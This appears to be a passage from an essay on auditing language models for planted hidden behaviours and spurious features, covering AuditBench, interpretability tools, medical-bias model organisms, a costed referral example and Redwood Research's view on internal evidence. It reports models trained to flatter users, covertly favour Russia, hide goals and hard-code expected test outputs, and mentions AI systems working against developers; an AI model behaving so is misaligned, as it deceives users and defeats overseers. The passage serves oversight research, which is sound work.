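Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, replaced the human teams with an AI agent so they could repeat the test many times. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests. The agent could talk to each model and use one extra tool before making ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

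The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with conversation alone. The best tools used only the model's inputs and outputs. The most successful raised the success rate to 58.0% by having a second AI model write many openings for the target model to continue as plain text, outside its usual role as an assistant. Sparse autoencoders made little difference overall. No tool improved on conversation by more than about two percentage points on the models that were hardest to audit. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, have since reached 59% with a small add-on that makes a model describe behaviour it has learned. The next-best tool in their tests reached 53%.

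One of the failures resembles a mistake a human labeller could make. Some of the models cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that produced only the expected test results. The autoencoder had a feature closely related to this cheating, for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agent saw the label, which was accurate, but missed its relevance and kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding.

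### What planted flaws leave out

A good score on planted flaws may not carry over to flaws that arise on their own. Karvonen and colleagues gave AI agents a transcript of a model's odd behaviour and asked whether a particular edit to the prompt would change it. Some agents could also read the model's internal activity, using autoencoder features or one of two tools that describe the activity in words. None of the three improved the agents' predictions, although all three had helped auditors find planted behaviour in earlier work.

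The likely reason is that planting a behaviour leaves traces. A model trained to keep a secret word may have that word active where nothing in the prompt calls for it, and an auditor can look for this anomaly. When behaviour arises naturally, the cause is usually something in the prompt. The tools nearly always mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but one tool's descriptions explicitly stated that the cause led to the behaviour for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. The agents were not allowed to switch features off, so this result counts against reading features but does not test ablation.

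The way researchers plant a flaw can also affect how easily it is found. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) gave language models three biases in answering medical questions: favouring a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis in women, aggressive treatment for young patients, and low doses for Asian patients. An AI auditor found the racial bias most often and the age bias least often. Among the models with the racial bias, those that kept more of their medical ability through training also revealed more about the bias. An overseer who tests a labeler on models damaged by clumsy training could therefore get a misleading score.

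Some models barely show the flaw they are supposed to have. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models and required each to show its hidden behaviour in more than half of the relevant answers, and clearly more often than an ordinary model. Only seven passed, so a labeler who reports nothing wrong with one of the other six may be right.

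Planted flaws are also a poor test of whether a labeler can tell legitimate cues from illegitimate ones, because the researchers choose cues that everyone would reject. A labeler can score perfectly on text tags and still accept the drain as a legitimate cue.

### Sending the right features to a specialist

Specialists are expensive, so an overseer can have non-experts judge the features first and refer only some to a specialist. The overseer can check the non-experts' labels against a specialist's. Cheplygina and colleagues did this for drains, using 1,592 X-rays that a radiologist had already labeled.

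The overseer should refer to an expert any feature the non-expert is unsure about. They should also refer the features that most affect the model's answers, however sure the non-expert is, because a non-expert may confidently approve the drain feature. The overseer can measure these effects by ablation without knowing what the features represent.

In an example with invented numbers, a classifier has 120 features to review, of which 24 are spurious. A layperson takes 3 minutes per feature at $30 an hour, or $1.50 each. A radiologist takes 5 minutes at $240 an hour, or $20 each, and is always right.

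The layperson is unsure about 20 features, 6 of which are spurious. Of the 100 they are sure about, 18 are spurious, and they flag 15 of these and pass 3. The overseer refers the 20 doubtful features and the 10 most influential features that the layperson confidently passed, which include the drain feature.

| Arrangement | Cost | Spurious features caught, out of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Layperson alone, guessing on the doubtful features | $180 | about 18 |
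| Layperson, with only the doubtful features referred | $580 | 21 |
| Layperson, with doubtful and influential features referred | $780 | 22 |
| Radiologist alone | $2,400 | 24 |

Spending the last $200 on referrals catches only one more feature, but it is the most damaging one. The two remaining features have little effect on the model's answers, at least on the data the overseer used to measure influence. A feature that rarely matters at one hospital could matter a great deal at another, so it would be sensible to repeat the measurement wherever the model will be used.

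The example overstates the radiologist's reliability, since specialists miss some cues and cannot see others. It also leaves out cases where the layperson wrongly flags an intended feature. An overseer should therefore also refer influential flagged features to a specialist before switching any of them off.

### Whether internal evidence can persuade anyone

After all these tests, an overseer who concludes that a model relies on something it shouldn't may still have to convince a hospital board or a company's management to withdraw the model. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that evidence from a model's internals is unlikely to achieve this without supporting evidence from the model's behaviour.

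Redwood Research's argument concerns AI systems that may be working against their developers. A well-tested tool that reads a model's internal activity might report that a proposed action would have terrible consequences, and that this is unlikely to be an accident. Redwood doubts that people would take expensive measures based on that report alone if they couldn't see the harm, even after someone explained it to them. A hospital that has paid for a pneumothorax classifier would probably react the same way. It could easily dismiss a report that one feature out of thousands looks suspicious, but it would find it much harder to ignore fifty X-rays on which the score collapses when someone erases the drain.

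Internal evidence still has uses on this view. It can help an investigator find inputs on which the model behaves badly, though Redwood Research warns that a hard enough search could make any model look bad. It can also support one interpretation of behaviour already observed, or trigger a commitment that an organisation made in advance. For example, a hospital could agree before an audit to retest the model if any highly influential feature remains unexplained.

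Behaviour can leave open the question an audit has to answer. Marks and colleagues point out that a model could show all 52 of their planted behaviours without having the goal of pleasing its graders. Similarly, behaviour cannot distinguish a drain detector from a lung-edge detector in an archive where drains and pneumothorax always occur together. Demanding behavioural proof there means waiting until the model is used on patients who have only one of the two, and some of them could be harmed first.

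Karvonen and colleagues note that people most need interpretability tools where there is no other way to check the answer, which is also where they know least about how far to trust the tools. They propose testing the tools on similar questions whose answers can be checked. If a tool consistently predicted behaviour correctly on those questions, there would be some reason to trust it where no one can check. They tried three tools, and none passed.

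For now, Redwood Research seems right about costly decisions that require convincing outsiders. An overseer needs much less evidence to order another test, collect X-rays from a different kind of hospital, or pay a radiologist $20 to look at one feature.
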